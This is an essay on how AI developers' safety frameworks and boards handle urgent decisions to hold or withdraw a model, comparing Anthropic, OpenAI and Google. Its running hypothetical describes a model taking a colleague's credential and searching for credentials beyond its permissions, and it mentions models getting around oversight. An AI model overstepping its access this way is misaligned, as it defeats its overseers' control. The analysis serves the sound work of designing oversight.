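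Two decision-makers are safer than one if either can stop a model, but less safe if both must agree to stop it. Suppose each would wrongly judge a dangerous model to be safe one time in five, independently of the other. If either can stop the model, it keeps running only when both are wrong, which happens 4% of the time. If both must agree, it keeps running when at least one is wrong, which happens 36% of the time. A single decision-maker would let it run 20% of the time. The real differences are smaller because the two executives read the same report and talk to the same people, so they will often be wrong together.

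Anthropic's joint decision works well for a new release, which presumably can't go ahead unless both approve. It is less clear for a model that is already running, because the policy doesn't specify whether the two must agree to continue or to stop. Adding a sentence that says both must agree to continue but either can stop the model would fix this.

The added sentence would matter if the officer and the chief executive disagreed. Suppose that on Saturday morning the officer wants to keep the model off until Monday's tests, while the chief executive wants the engineers back at work because a launch is close. At OpenAI the chief executive would win, since the framework gives the head of safety no veto. Anthropic has not published a way to break a tie, so the outcome might depend on the officer's standing and willingness to push. With the added sentence, the model would stay off while they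 argued.

An overcautious officer could block useful work for weeks. A time limit would help. If the officer and the chief executive have not settled their dispute within, say, two days, it would go to the board.

### Where the officer should sit

Anthropic's policy requires only that the officer be "a designated member of staff", so a head of research could hold the post. There is a good case for this, because a research leader can read the Friday log without help and probably knows which other models had the same training. Engineers will also take a research leader's call. An officer from the legal or compliance department might spend the first hour asking about basic terms such as "credential", and would depend on the researchers to explain them.

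On the other hand, a research leader is usually responsible for the schedule that a hold would disrupt. Even an honest leader will more readily believe an innocent explanation when the alternative is a month's delay. An independent officer has less to lose and is less likely to hear the evaluator's report as criticism of their own team.

Constantin describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026 and divided the work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team, but the division of the work is not in dispute. Specialists probably judge their own subjects better than a general team would, but Constantin worries that no single team now has an overall view of the risks. For example, if a model takes somebody else's credential, the incident concerns both its cyberattack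 skills and whether it accepts limits. The cybersecurity lead could reasonably regard the second issue as another team's responsibility. A head of safety above all the specialists solves this, provided the evaluator can reach that person.

The hardest case for a research leader serving as the responsible officer is a finding about the officer's own project. Anthropic's policy partly addresses this. When staff report the officer's conduct, at least one recipient must be a board member, and staff can take breach reports in general to an executive who does not report to the officer. But the Friday finding is a hazard report, and the policy does not require the officer to step aside from decisions about a model the officer's own team built.

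A reasonable compromise is to let a research leader hold the post but choose the first deputy from outside research. The deputy would take over whenever the officer's team had produced the model or had deadlines that depended on it. The company should be able to tell from an organisation chart whether the deputy should take over, because people rarely recognise their own bias.

The chief executive has the same conflict over every model the company makes, and no reporting line can remove it. For models that can automate AI research, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt controls that stop employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", from bypassing the rules on how the models may be used. Anthropic does not commit to doing this unilaterally, and the recommendation concerns misuse rather than holds. Still, a company that accepts it would struggle to explain why its chief executive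 should be able to lift a safety hold alone.

### When nobody can reach the chief executive

Suppose the chief executive boarded a long flight at six on Friday and will land at noon on Saturday. OpenAI's framework allows "a person designated by them" to act instead, but only if the chief executive designated somebody before takeoff. The framework's fast track for urgent cases doesn't help, because the chair of the advisory group must still coordinate with OpenAI Leadership, which means the chief executive or designee. At Anthropic, the officer could presumably stop an internal model as an ordinary management decision, but the policy doesn't authorize the officer to make the joint determination alone, and it names no substitute for either person.

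Deputies matter most when a decision requires two people. If a company can reach any given executive within half an hour on four weekends out of five, it can reach both the chief executive and the responsible officer 64% of the time. If each has one deputy who is equally easy to reach, the company can reach someone for both roles 92% of the time. If either executive may order a hold alone, the company can reach at least one of them 96% of the time, even without deputies. A company that is slow to agree on a deputy list can therefore still get most of the benefit by letting either executive order a hold alone.

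A list of deputies also goes out of date. By August 2026, four senior people had left OpenAI, including its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and a former leader of its AI safety teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In May, OpenAI had included the Head of Safety Systems and the Head of Preparedness among those who could propose changes to its governance framework. Within three months, the Head of Safety Systems had left and the Financial Times was reporting the end of the Preparedness team. A deputy list should therefore name posts as well as people, and someone should call every number on it whenever a senior employee leaves.

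A long list of deputies has drawbacks. Each extra person with the power to stop a product is one more an attacker could impersonate on the phone, and staff who dislike one deputy's answer may try the next. Calling deputies in a fixed order deals with the second problem, and calling back on a known number deals with most of the first. A deputy who knows little about the model will probably err towards caution, which is tolerable for an internal tool over a weekend but more damaging for a public product. Deputies therefore need full power to impose a hold, while lifting one could wait for the officer or require two deputies together.

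### When a hold should end

Some holds should lapse unless a senior person confirms them. A duty officer will stop a model more readily if the decision lasts only 12 hours, since a mistake wastes one night's work. An expiry time also forces senior people to look at the evidence.

A hold that expires automatically could return the model to use without anybody having judged it safe. If the chief executive is on a flight and the officer's phone is off, a 12-hour hold imposed at 8.10 on Friday evening would end at 8.10 on Saturday morning. OpenAI's 30-minute rule has the safer default, because the activity stops when the teams run out of time.

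A company can keep most of the benefit of an expiry time if an expired hold stays in force and the decision passes to someone else. Suppose the duty officer suspends the internal model on Friday until 8.10 the next morning. If nobody has confirmed or lifted the hold by then, the model stays off and the decision passes to the first deputy, who has a few hours before it passes to the second. Anyone who extends the hold writes down the reason and a new expiry time, and anyone who lifts it needs a second signature and a note of what has changed since Friday. This is slightly bureaucratic, but each decision takes only a few lines of text.

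Public products need a different default because a long outage can itself do harm. A hold on a public product could narrow at its expiry time. For example, a company might switch off a feature for everyone on Friday night and, if nobody has confirmed the danger by morning, restore it for approved customers while the investigation continues. The company would have to decide in advance which customers qualify.

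### Why not just phone the chief executive?

A sceptic would say that most of these procedures are pointless, because in a real crisis people phone the chief executive, who gathers whoever seems useful and decides. AI companies are young, and some of their chief executives are founders who follow the research closely. Written rules may even do harm if staff spend the first hour checking whether they have the right form.

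OpenAI's handling of Astra in August 2026 seems at first to support this view. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, the company announced that it had concluded "last night" that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in the model. The conclusion followed a few days of test results and expert assessments, and an organisation that can reach such a conclusion that quickly seems to have little need of a procedure.

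But the people who made that decision had criteria that the company had written 16 months earlier. The Preparedness Framework defined the critical level, which includes the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. If a model reached that level, the company had to halt further development until it had specified the safeguards such a model needs. Without that text, people who wanted to release the model and people who didn't would have started by arguing about what counts as dangerous. The written threshold helps explain why the decision was fast, though it doesn't prove that the decision was right or that the company then followed its own rule exactly.

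An employee also has to be confident enough to make the phone call. Very few would call the chief executive on a Friday evening about a log they can't explain, and a chief executive with 5,000 employees would not want such calls from all of them. If employees wait until the evidence justifies a call, the model may run for another day in the meantime.

Within weeks of its models' attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI adopted a rule that paged teams pause suspicious activity without waiting for the chief executive. This is only one company's judgement, but it came just after a real emergency.

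The sceptic is right about parts of the frameworks. Employees learn little from a sentence that gives the chief executive the final decision, since they already assume it. A rule requiring the chief executive and the officer to agree before anyone could stop a model would be worse than having no rule and a good contact list.

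## Convening the safety advisers

After the engineer on shift stops the sessions at 8.10 on Friday evening, someone senior must decide by the next morning whether the model stays off. That depends on what the credential gave access to, why the model used it and whether related models do the same. Few executives could judge all of that alone. OpenAI and Google both have standing groups of advisers for such questions. OpenAI has published more about how its group works, including a written fast track that shortens the normal review in urgent cases. Neither company's safety framework sets a quorum.

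### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the rules for the Safety Advisory Group in about a page at the back. The chief executive or a designee appoints the members and the chair. Members serve one-year terms, which the chief executive may renew, and OpenAI expects the chair to rotate. The framework does not say how many members the group has.

For a planned release, the group works from a Capabilities Report, which contains the test results, and a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, the protection against each, and the risk that remains. Before the chief executive decides, the group can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones.

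In an emergency, it would help that the chair makes any final decision the group needs without a vote, and that one person may be enough to give the group's advice. The group has no power to "filibuster", meaning to block a decision by dragging out the discussion. The chief executive can decide without it, and so can stop the model even if no adviser is available.

Unfortunately, the chief executive can also restart a model without hearing from the advisers. OpenAI could still let the chief executive impose a hold alone but require the advisers' written recommendation before anyone lifts it.

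The members also owe their seats to the person they advise, so a member who argues for an expensive hold may worry about reappointment. One-year terms bring in fresh views, but they also mean some members may face their first emergency within weeks of joining.

The group also makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, which could matter on Friday night. At OpenAI, the evaluator would need the group, or at least its chair, to find out whether the rules apply, whereas at Anthropic the responsible officer can settle such a question in one phone call.

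### The fast track on a Friday evening

The two-sentence fast-track clause applies in the "rare case" that a risk of severe harm develops rapidly. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model picking up a colleague's credential is far less serious than that. But the clause's example is a change in the company's understanding of a model's safety that needs an urgent response, which fits the Friday finding fairly well. The evaluator could argue for or against using the clause, and a cautious employee might decide that the case isn't serious enough to bother the company's leaders.

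If the evaluator thinks the clause applies, the next step is a request. The framework states that "we can request a fast track", where "we" is OpenAI, but it does not specify whether an evaluator may make the request or must persuade a manager first. It also gives no contact for receiving a request at night.

The group must then "process the report urgently". On Friday evening, the evaluator is worried and has a log, but there is no report yet. A Capabilities Report is based on a full set of tests, which could take days. A sensible chair would accept a phone call and a copy of the log, but an employee who reads the clause literally might spend the night writing a report before contacting the group.

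"Urgently" could mean an hour or a week. The clause sets no deadline for the first call or the recommendation, and no quorum.

The second sentence is the most useful because it has the chair coordinate with the chief executive for an "immediate reaction" as needed, so the company can act before the group finishes its review. But the clause sets no default for when the chair can't reach the chief executive, and a hold is not among the group's usual recommendations.

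The beta version of the framework (OpenAI, 2023) answered one of these questions by giving the right to request a fast track to the Preparedness team, which ran the tests for catastrophic risks. It also made the advisory group responsible for maintaining the fast track. The 2025 text replaced the team with "we" and dropped the maintenance duty from the group's list of tasks. The new wording may be an improvement if it means that anyone can ask. Constantin reports that OpenAI disputes that it disbanded the Preparedness team in July 2026, so under the old wording staff might now be arguing about who could still make a request.

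The 2025 version slightly weakened the group's position by dropping two other rules. Under the beta, the chief executive consulted the board when choosing members, and the chair sent each case to the board and the chief executive at the same time. The beta also included a general commitment to document reports and decisions, whereas the current commitment covers only reports to the group and the group's own decisions. If the chief executive decides alone, the framework does not clearly require anyone to record why.

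OpenAI's published summary of its incident response plan does not mention the advisory group or the fast track. A company could easily have incident response and the advisory process running at the same time, with the response team treating the matter as a faulty permission while the advisers wait for a report.

When OpenAI announced its conclusion about the Astra model on 7 August 2026, it mentioned neither the fast-track clause nor the advisory group. Outsiders cannot tell whether the group met before the decision or the chief executive used the right to decide without it, so the case is poor evidence of whether the clause works.

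*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company is rewriting the whole framework, which gives it a chance to fix the clause. Specifying who can request a meeting, the deadline for holding it and the quorum would take three sentences.

### Google's four bodies

Google has described four bodies that might advise on a dangerous model or decide what happens to it. The table draws on Google's *Progress Report* (2026), Google DeepMind's undated web page *Responsibility & Safety*, and two posts by Google DeepMind (2025). The April post describes the AGI Safety Council (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can match people at most tasks). The December post describes the work of the Responsibility and Safety Council.

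| Body | Who leads it or sits on it | What it does | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch Review forum | Not stated | Approves the release of models | February 2026 |
| Responsibility and Safety Council | Google DeepMind's chief operating officer, Lila Ibrahim, and its vice president for responsibility, Helen King, as co-chairs | Reviews projects against Google's AI principles, reviews safety assessments and monitors emerging risks | December 2025 |
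| AGI Safety Council | Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind | Analyses extreme risks from future AGI and recommends safety measures | April 2025 |
| AGI Futures Council | Senior managers at Google and directors of its parent company, Alphabet | Advises the board and management on the long-term effects of AGI | February 2026 |

Only the Launch Review forum has a stated power to approve anything. It is probably the "appropriate governance function" that must accept the remaining risk before Google releases a model, although Google's framework doesn't identify it as such. It is less clear whether a forum for launches would handle a model already running inside the company. The AGI Safety Council's subject is closest to the Friday finding, but its role is to make recommendations. The AGI Futures Council deals with matters such as international standards and the sharing of benefits, so it is an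 unlikely place to take a finding from a log.

Some of these bodies may no longer exist. Google reorganised its AI work in August and September 2026, and Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become the unit's chairman. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports that about 90 people who work on AI responsibility moved from DeepMind to the department that handles lobbying and public policy. The Launch Review forum almost certainly survives in some form, because somebody has to approve releases. There is no sign that Google abolished the AGI Futures Council, whose members come from above DeepMind. The survival of the other two councils is less certain. DeepMind's head of responsibility co-chaired the Responsibility and Safety Council, so the transfer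 could have changed its membership or ended it.

The transfer matters for urgent decisions even if every council survived. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes fears that the team will lose access, independence and some of its ability to detect threats. Access probably matters most at short notice. An adviser in another department may need permission to see an unreleased model's logs, and the person who grants it may be unavailable outside working hours. Google could avoid this delay by giving named advisers standing access.

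### From an alert to a response plan

Google's framework has its own process for acting on worrying test results. Google sets capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, and a lower alert threshold for each, designed to flag a model that might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. For example, if the alert threshold for cyberattacks were success in six of ten practice attacks, a new version of a model that succeeded in seven would cross it.

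Google would then assess how close the model is to the critical level and analyse the risk, with help from internal and outside experts "as needed". The response plan draws on this analysis and usually consists of stronger protection against theft of the model, stronger limits on its use, or both. If the model is far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may simply raise the alert threshold.

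This is a sound way to gain time during planned testing, because a company that waits until a model reaches the critical level may need weeks to build safeguards it should already have. Google can also test more often if progress is fast enough to use up the safety margin. But the framework sets no deadline for the analysis or the response plan, and it doesn't restrict the model while staff work on them.

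The Friday finding fits this route badly. The nearest category in Google's framework is "Stealth and Situational Awareness", which concerns a model's ability to understand its surroundings and get around basic oversight. Google treats this as a Tracked Capability Level, a lower type of threshold introduced in April 2026, and the framework defines alert thresholds only for the critical levels. Once a model reaches the tracked level, Google periodically assesses the risk that the model undermines human control, including during internal use, and adds safeguards if the risk is unacceptable. Periodic assessments could well catch a slow trend, but they are too slow for an ongoing credential theft, which someone needs to report by phone.

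A Google employee who consulted the framework for that call would find only the short governance paragraph, which mentions "escalation procedures" for legal, compliance and safety reviews without explaining what the procedures are. The post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a member of the research organisation GovAI, calls this part thin and objects that Google leaves out who holds each responsibility, how a concern moves upward, who has the power to stop a deployment and how the company settles disputes between teams. The published text does omit these details.

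Unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, Google has not published a separate compliance framework, a choice the same author welcomes. An evaluator at Google therefore has the advantage of searching only one public document, but at present will find only that paragraph.

### How many advisers a company can reach

Suppose an advisory group has seven members, and the company can reach each of them within two hours with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The chance of reaching at least *k* of *n* members comes from the binomial formula:

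P(at least *k*) = Σ C(*n*, *j*) × *p*^*j* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *j*), summed over *j* from *k* to *n*

Here *p* is the chance of reaching one member, and C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* members from *n*. There are 35 ways to choose four members from seven, so the chance of reaching exactly four is 35 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3³, or about 23%. The chances for exactly five, six and seven are 32%, 25% and 8%. The chance of reaching at least four is the sum of all four chances, or 87%.

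The table compares this with other arrangements. The last column repeats the calculation for an evening when people are harder to reach, such as a public holiday, and the probability of reaching each person is only 0.3.

| Who must take part | Each person reachable with probability 0.7 | Each person reachable with probability 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| All seven members | 8% | Under 0.1% |
| At least five of seven | 65% | 3% |
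| At least four of seven | 87% | 13% |
| A chair with no deputy | 70% | 30% |
| One officer or one deputy | 91% | 51% |
| One officer or either of two deputies | 97% | 66% |

A rule that everyone must take part would fail on most evenings. Requiring a simple majority would work fairly well on an ordinary evening, and better than relying on a chair who has no deputy. OpenAI's rule that the chair decides for the group therefore saves time only if someone can reach the chair. Naming one deputy would raise the chance of reaching someone who can decide from 70% to 91%.

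The 87% is too optimistic because the calculation assumes that each member's availability is independent of the others'. Most members sleep at the same hours and take the same public holidays, and they may all be on the same flight to a company retreat. Suppose the company can reach each member with probability 0.8 on four evenings out of five, and 0.3 on the fifth. The average is still 0.7, but the chance of reaching four members falls to 80%, and nearly nine in ten of the failures happen on the bad evenings. A company that tests its phone list on an ordinary evening would miss most of the problem.

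Shared absences hurt a majority rule more than a list of deputies. On an evening when many people are away, the company has a 13% chance of reaching four of its seven advisers, but a 66% chance of reaching an officer or one of two deputies. It could raise the 66% chance by choosing deputies in different time zones and barring them from travelling together.

### What a group adds

A group helps mainly because its members have different expertise. A security specialist can tell what the stolen credential gave access to, while a researcher who worked on training can tell whether the model has learned to treat permission errors as obstacles to work around. Either of them alone might close the case too early. OpenAI's framework also lets the group consult outside experts, although on a Friday evening this would work only if the experts had already signed confidentiality agreements.

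A group also makes disagreement easier. An evaluator may find it hard to contradict the chief executive, but a group member whose job is to assess the evidence has a reason to do so. Members may still hold back on a hurried call, since people tend to agree with whoever speaks first. Each member could send the chair a one-line view before the call, which takes a minute and lets the chair check whether members who agree on the call also agreed beforehand.

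The third benefit is a record of the evidence and the reasoning. OpenAI promises to document the group's reasoning, and employees can request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation on capability levels and safeguards, with limits for sensitive information. An executive who overrules written advice also has more to explain afterwards.

Requiring a quorum can delay a decision, and how much the delay matters depends on whether a hold is already in place. Spending two hours finding a fourth member allows two more hours of possible harm if the model is still running, but only takes up part of some engineers' evening if it is off. The company should therefore never need a quorum to impose a hold. It should need one for advice to lift a hold, and the hold should stay in force if the quorum isn't reached. For a public product, a smaller number of members could be enough to recommend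 restoring access for approved customers only.

### On-call members and later review

One remedy is a small emergency subgroup whose members are on call, so that they keep their phones on and stay near a computer. Making the group smaller doesn't help by itself. If any two of three members make a quorum and the company can reach each with probability 0.7, it gets a quorum 78% of the time, which is less often than if it needed four out of seven. If being on call raises the probability for each to 0.95, the company reaches at least two of the three 99% of the time.

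Being on call is a burden for senior people. With seven members and three on call each week, each member would be on duty three weeks in seven. Adding five trained deputies would reduce this to one week in four. The cost looks modest beside OpenAI's other spending on safety. Constantin reports that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. Both companies already accept the principle of on-call cover in security. OpenAI's framework requires security staff to be on call around the clock for its more capable models, and Google lists round-the-clock incident response among the measures its recommended security level may include.

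The three people on call may not include the right specialist. A company can keep a list of experts in each subject who can join the call without counting towards the quorum. It should also avoid putting three members from the same team on duty in the same week.

A later review by the full group would catch some of the mistakes that a tired subgroup makes. It works best for holds, because the worst result of an unnecessary hold is usually lost work. It protects less when the subgroup has recommended restarting a model, since the harm may happen before the full group meets. The company should therefore wait for the larger quorum before a restart when the delay is tolerable.

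A fast-track clause that covers all this could be short:

- Any employee may request a fast track by calling a number that reaches the three members on call. A log or a spoken description is enough.
- Two of the three make a quorum. They speak within two hours and recommend what should happen next, in writing.
- Any hold stays in force if they miss the deadline or disagree.
- The full group reviews the case within seven days, including any decision that the chief executive made without advice.

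Under this clause, the Friday evaluator could call at 8.15 and have two advisers on the line by 10.15. The advisers probably couldn't explain the model's behaviour by then, but they could recommend keeping it off overnight, ask the security team to trace what the credential opened, and arrange to speak again at 7.00 on Saturday morning, before the duty officer's hold is due for confirmation at 8.10.

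## Notifying and convening the board

By 8.10 on Saturday morning, the responsible officer has confirmed the hold on the internal model, but nobody has told a director. This may not break any rule in the published frameworks. A board of directors oversees the company and can usually dismiss its chief executive, but its role in safety decisions varies. Management may only have to inform the board, the board may be able to reverse management's decision, or management may need the board's approval before acting. Management can inform directors with one message, but getting their approval can take days if they are hard to reach.

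| Company | Who must hear | Who can reverse a decision | Who must approve first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, promptly after executives approve a Risk Report; the board, promptly after the company confirms a breach with a material safety risk | The board, under general company law | The board and the Trust, if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors create |
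| OpenAI | The Safety and Security Committee, which can see the company's safety processes and demand reports | The board; the committee can also require safeguards or halt a release | The committee, which has an approval right over safety and security actions |

### Anthropic's board and its Trust

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of outsiders with no financial stake in Anthropic, and its main power is to choose directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by outside lawyers who advised the company, described a body of experts in AI and ethics that would gain the power to elect most of the board over time. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, confirms that the Trust can elect and remove a majority of the directors. Some trustees come from outside the AI field,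 such as the astrophysicist appointed in October 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

The Trust cannot order anyone to stop a model. Anthropic describes the Trust's work as selecting directors and advising the board and the company's leaders. Under version 3.4 of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the Trust also receives regular briefings and can request an outside review of a Risk Report. Trustees who thought a running model was dangerous could press the directors to act or, in an extreme case, replace some of them, but neither would help much in an emergency outside working hours.

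The board becomes entitled to information late in the process. After the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a Risk Report, Anthropic requires them to promptly share the report, their decisions and their colleagues' criticism with the board and the Trust. The board also gets quarterly updates on reported breaches of the policy, and prompt notice if the company finds that a breach is real and carries a material safety risk. The Friday finding triggers none of these duties, because nobody has approved a Risk Report or broken the policy, so directors might not read about the stolen credential until months later.

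The approval rule applies to planned decisions to move forward. It has no deadline or fallback if directors or trustees are unavailable. Like the executives' joint decision, it also leaves unclear whether a model already in use must stay off while a decision is pending.

Anthropic's policy contains no clause that lets the board reverse the two executives, but it hardly needs one, because Delaware law puts the company's business under the board's direction. However, the chief executive could prevail if the board splits evenly. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes seven board seats in early October 2026. The Trust had filled three of its four, so six directors were serving, and the chief executive could break a tie, even one over whether to overrule the chief executive. The author expected Anthropic to change its certificate of incorporation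 again before the share sale, so this rule may no longer apply. Filling the empty seat would also remove the most likely cause of a tie.

The share sale adds commercial pressure. According to The Irish Times' *After Anthropic's public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026), Anthropic will probably spend its first years as a listed company asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. They can therefore lawfully approve an expensive pause, but must weigh its cost.

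### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the board's Safety and Security Committee can see the company's safety processes, review decisions and demand reports. The full board may reverse a decision or order a different course. The committee's position became stronger in October 2025, when OpenAI reorganised into a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit. The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed the change because they supervise charities, and both agreed not to object in return for commitments.

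The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments to Delaware, and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is the signed agreement with California. Both confirm that the committee can require safeguards, up to halting the release of a model, even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee belongs to the nonprofit, so the company's directors cannot dissolve it. The California agreement also provides for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety and security actions.

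The agreements also require the company's directors to consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, when deciding safety and security matters. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests, so nobody in an emergency meeting could properly argue for keeping a model on sale because of next quarter's revenue, although a director at Anthropic could.

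Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission. It singled out the committee's power to halt a release. That power clearly covers a planned launch, but the model in the Friday case is an internal tool that nobody is about to release. The committee could probably still order a hold, because it oversees development as well as deployment and "mitigation measures" is a broad term. An executive who wanted the engineers back at work could dispute the order. OpenAI could prevent the dispute by stating that the power covers internal use and models already on sale.

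The committee's independence depends heavily on its chair, Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reports that the two boards were otherwise identical at the time of the reorganisation. Page Hedley, a former OpenAI employee, observed that this undermines the nonprofit's power to hire and fire the company's directors, since most of the nonprofit's directors would be firing themselves. OpenAI promised that within a year at least one more director would serve only on the nonprofit's board. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. One advantage of the overlap is that a single call can convene both boards in an emergency.

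A third OpenAI board, the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees severe risks for the purposes of EU law. OpenAI will present material changes to its governance framework to these directors and to the Safety and Security Committee, but the framework's chapter on incidents does not mention notifying either body when one occurs. The EU Code of Practice can require a report within days, so the Irish directors need early notice. If the evaluator works in San Francisco, 7.40 on Friday evening is 3.40 on Saturday morning in Dublin.

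### Boards under a controlling founder

At some developers, a chief executive whom the board overrules may be able to remove the directors. Under Delaware's default rule, whoever holds a majority of the votes can remove directors without giving a reason. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive and chairman, holds most of its votes, and Elon Musk controls xAI. Anthropic's founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on general matters after the share sale, but those votes do not cover the directors whom the Trust elects.

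Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold roughly half the votes at Alphabet, Google's parent company. Some of Alphabet's directors sit on Google's AGI Futures Council, but the council has no published role in incidents. Microsoft has no controlling founder. It is incorporated in Washington State, so the Delaware rules below don't apply to it.

### How fast Delaware law lets a board act

Anthropic and OpenAI's nonprofit are Delaware corporations. Section 141 of Delaware's General Corporation Law sets no minimum notice for a board meeting, so each company chooses its own notice period in its bylaws, the internal rules for matters such as meetings and votes. Companies that list shares in the United States generally have to file their bylaws with the Securities and Exchange Commission, so anyone can look up a listed developer's notice period.

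Directors can meet by telephone as long as everyone on the call can hear everyone else. A quorum is a majority of the directors, unless the company sets a higher number or its bylaws set a lower one, which cannot be less than a third. A majority of the directors present then decides. On a board of nine, five directors can hold a meeting and three of them can carry a vote. If the bylaws lowered the quorum to three, two directors could withdraw a product or put it back on sale.

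A board meeting called on short notice can still be valid if the directors waive notice. Under section 229 of the Delaware Code, a director can do this in writing or electronically, before or after the meeting. Attending also counts as a waiver, unless the director attends only to object at the start that the meeting was not lawfully called.

A board can also act without meeting if every member consents in writing or electronically. OpenAI's nonprofit board used this method to set out the Safety and Security Committee's authority in a document dated Sunday, 15 September 2024. Unanimous consent works well for matters that everyone has already discussed, but it fails when a director cannot be reached or when the board wants to overrule a chief executive who is also a director.

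The provision on committees is probably the most useful one for urgent decisions. A board can give a committee of one or more directors nearly all of its powers over running the business, and can name alternates in advance to replace absent members. By default, a majority of the committee's serving members is a quorum, so two members of a three-person committee can make a decision by phone. The company can choose another number, again no lower than a third.

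Section 110 of the Delaware Code allows emergency bylaws that let any officer or director call a board meeting and count whoever attends as a quorum. The law applies to attacks on the United States, nuclear disasters, catastrophes such as epidemics, and similar emergencies. Skadden (2021) dates the current wording to a July 2020 amendment, during the COVID-19 pandemic. According to Best Lawyers, about a fifth of US-incorporated companies in the S&P 500 had emergency bylaws in August 2021.

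A model that obtains a colleague's credential is clearly not a catastrophe of the kind that emergency bylaws require. A model that shuts down hospitals might be, but a company would not want to argue the point during an urgent decision. Emergency bylaws also risk letting executives vote on the board's review of their own decision because, unless the company provides otherwise, officers who are present count as directors, in order of rank, if needed for a quorum. Ordinary bylaws with a short notice period are safer and cover less severe cases.

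### A nine-member board on Saturday night

Suppose that on Saturday evening the company's investigators find the same behaviour in a model already on sale. In three customers' sessions, it searched for credentials outside the folder it had permission to use. The responsible officer switches off the model's ability to run programs and wants to withdraw the product completely, but only the chief executive or the board may do that. The chief executive wants to wait until Monday. At 9.45 the officer rings the chair of the board.

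The company has nine directors, including the chief executive, and its bylaws require 24 hours' notice for a special meeting. At 10.00 the chair messages all nine and asks them to join a call at 11.00. Six join. A seventh is at a wedding and replies with a waiver of notice. The other two are asleep and will see the message at 9.00 on Sunday. The six on the call vote four to two to withdraw the model.

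Six directors are enough for a quorum, and four votes are a majority of those present, but the notice makes the decision vulnerable. Delaware courts have treated board decisions as void when any director was not given the notice that the bylaws required. The two sleeping directors can cure the defect by signing waivers on Sunday morning, but if one of them sides with the chief executive and refuses, the decision is open to challenge. The chief executive could also have joined the call only to object to the short notice. A long notice period therefore gives anyone who opposes a withdrawal a way to delay it.

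| Route | What it needs | Earliest secure decision |
|---|---|---|
| Full board, 24 hours' notice | Five directors | 10.00 p.m. on Sunday |
| Full board, one hour's notice, with waivers | Five directors, and waivers from all who are absent or object | 9.00 a.m. on Sunday, if nobody refuses |
| Full board, under a bylaw that allows one hour's notice for urgent safety matters | Five directors | 11.00 p.m. on Saturday |
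| Written consent without a meeting | Agreement from all nine | None, because the chief executive disagrees |
| Safety committee of three, under a rule that allows 15 minutes' notice | Two members | 10.15 p.m. on Saturday |

The committee can act fastest, but only if the board has already given it the power to withdraw a product. Two directors who have had 15 minutes to absorb the evidence will depend almost entirely on what the officer tells them. It would be sensible to make their order provisional, so that the product stays off until the full board meets on Sunday night to consider the chief executive's case.

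Even the fastest route takes half an hour after the officer calls the chair, and the slowest takes a full day, so it helps that the officer has already switched off the dangerous feature.

### OpenAI's board in November 2023

A board can act quickly and still have its decision reversed, as happened at OpenAI in 2023. On Friday 17 November, the nonprofit's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all employees then threatened to leave, and investors pressed for Altman's return. Within five days, OpenAI announced that he would come back, with a mostly new board. Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* traces the company's later reorganisation to this episode.

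Four of the board's six members made the decision. The other two were Altman and Greg Brockman, who was both the company's president and the board's chair. The four therefore could not act by unanimous written consent, and they could hardly have relied on the chair to call the meeting. The same difficulty could arise at Anthropic, where Daniela Amodei is both president and chair of the board, and her brother is the chief executive. A procedure for urgent meetings should let any two directors, or a safety committee chair who has no management job, call one.

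The directors also had poor sources of information. Helen Toner, one of the four, said in a 2024 podcast interview that the board had learned from Twitter of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. An outside law firm later reviewed Altman's removal. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review, the firm attributed the decision to a breakdown of trust, not to worries about product safety. The firm also found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond to the board's concerns.

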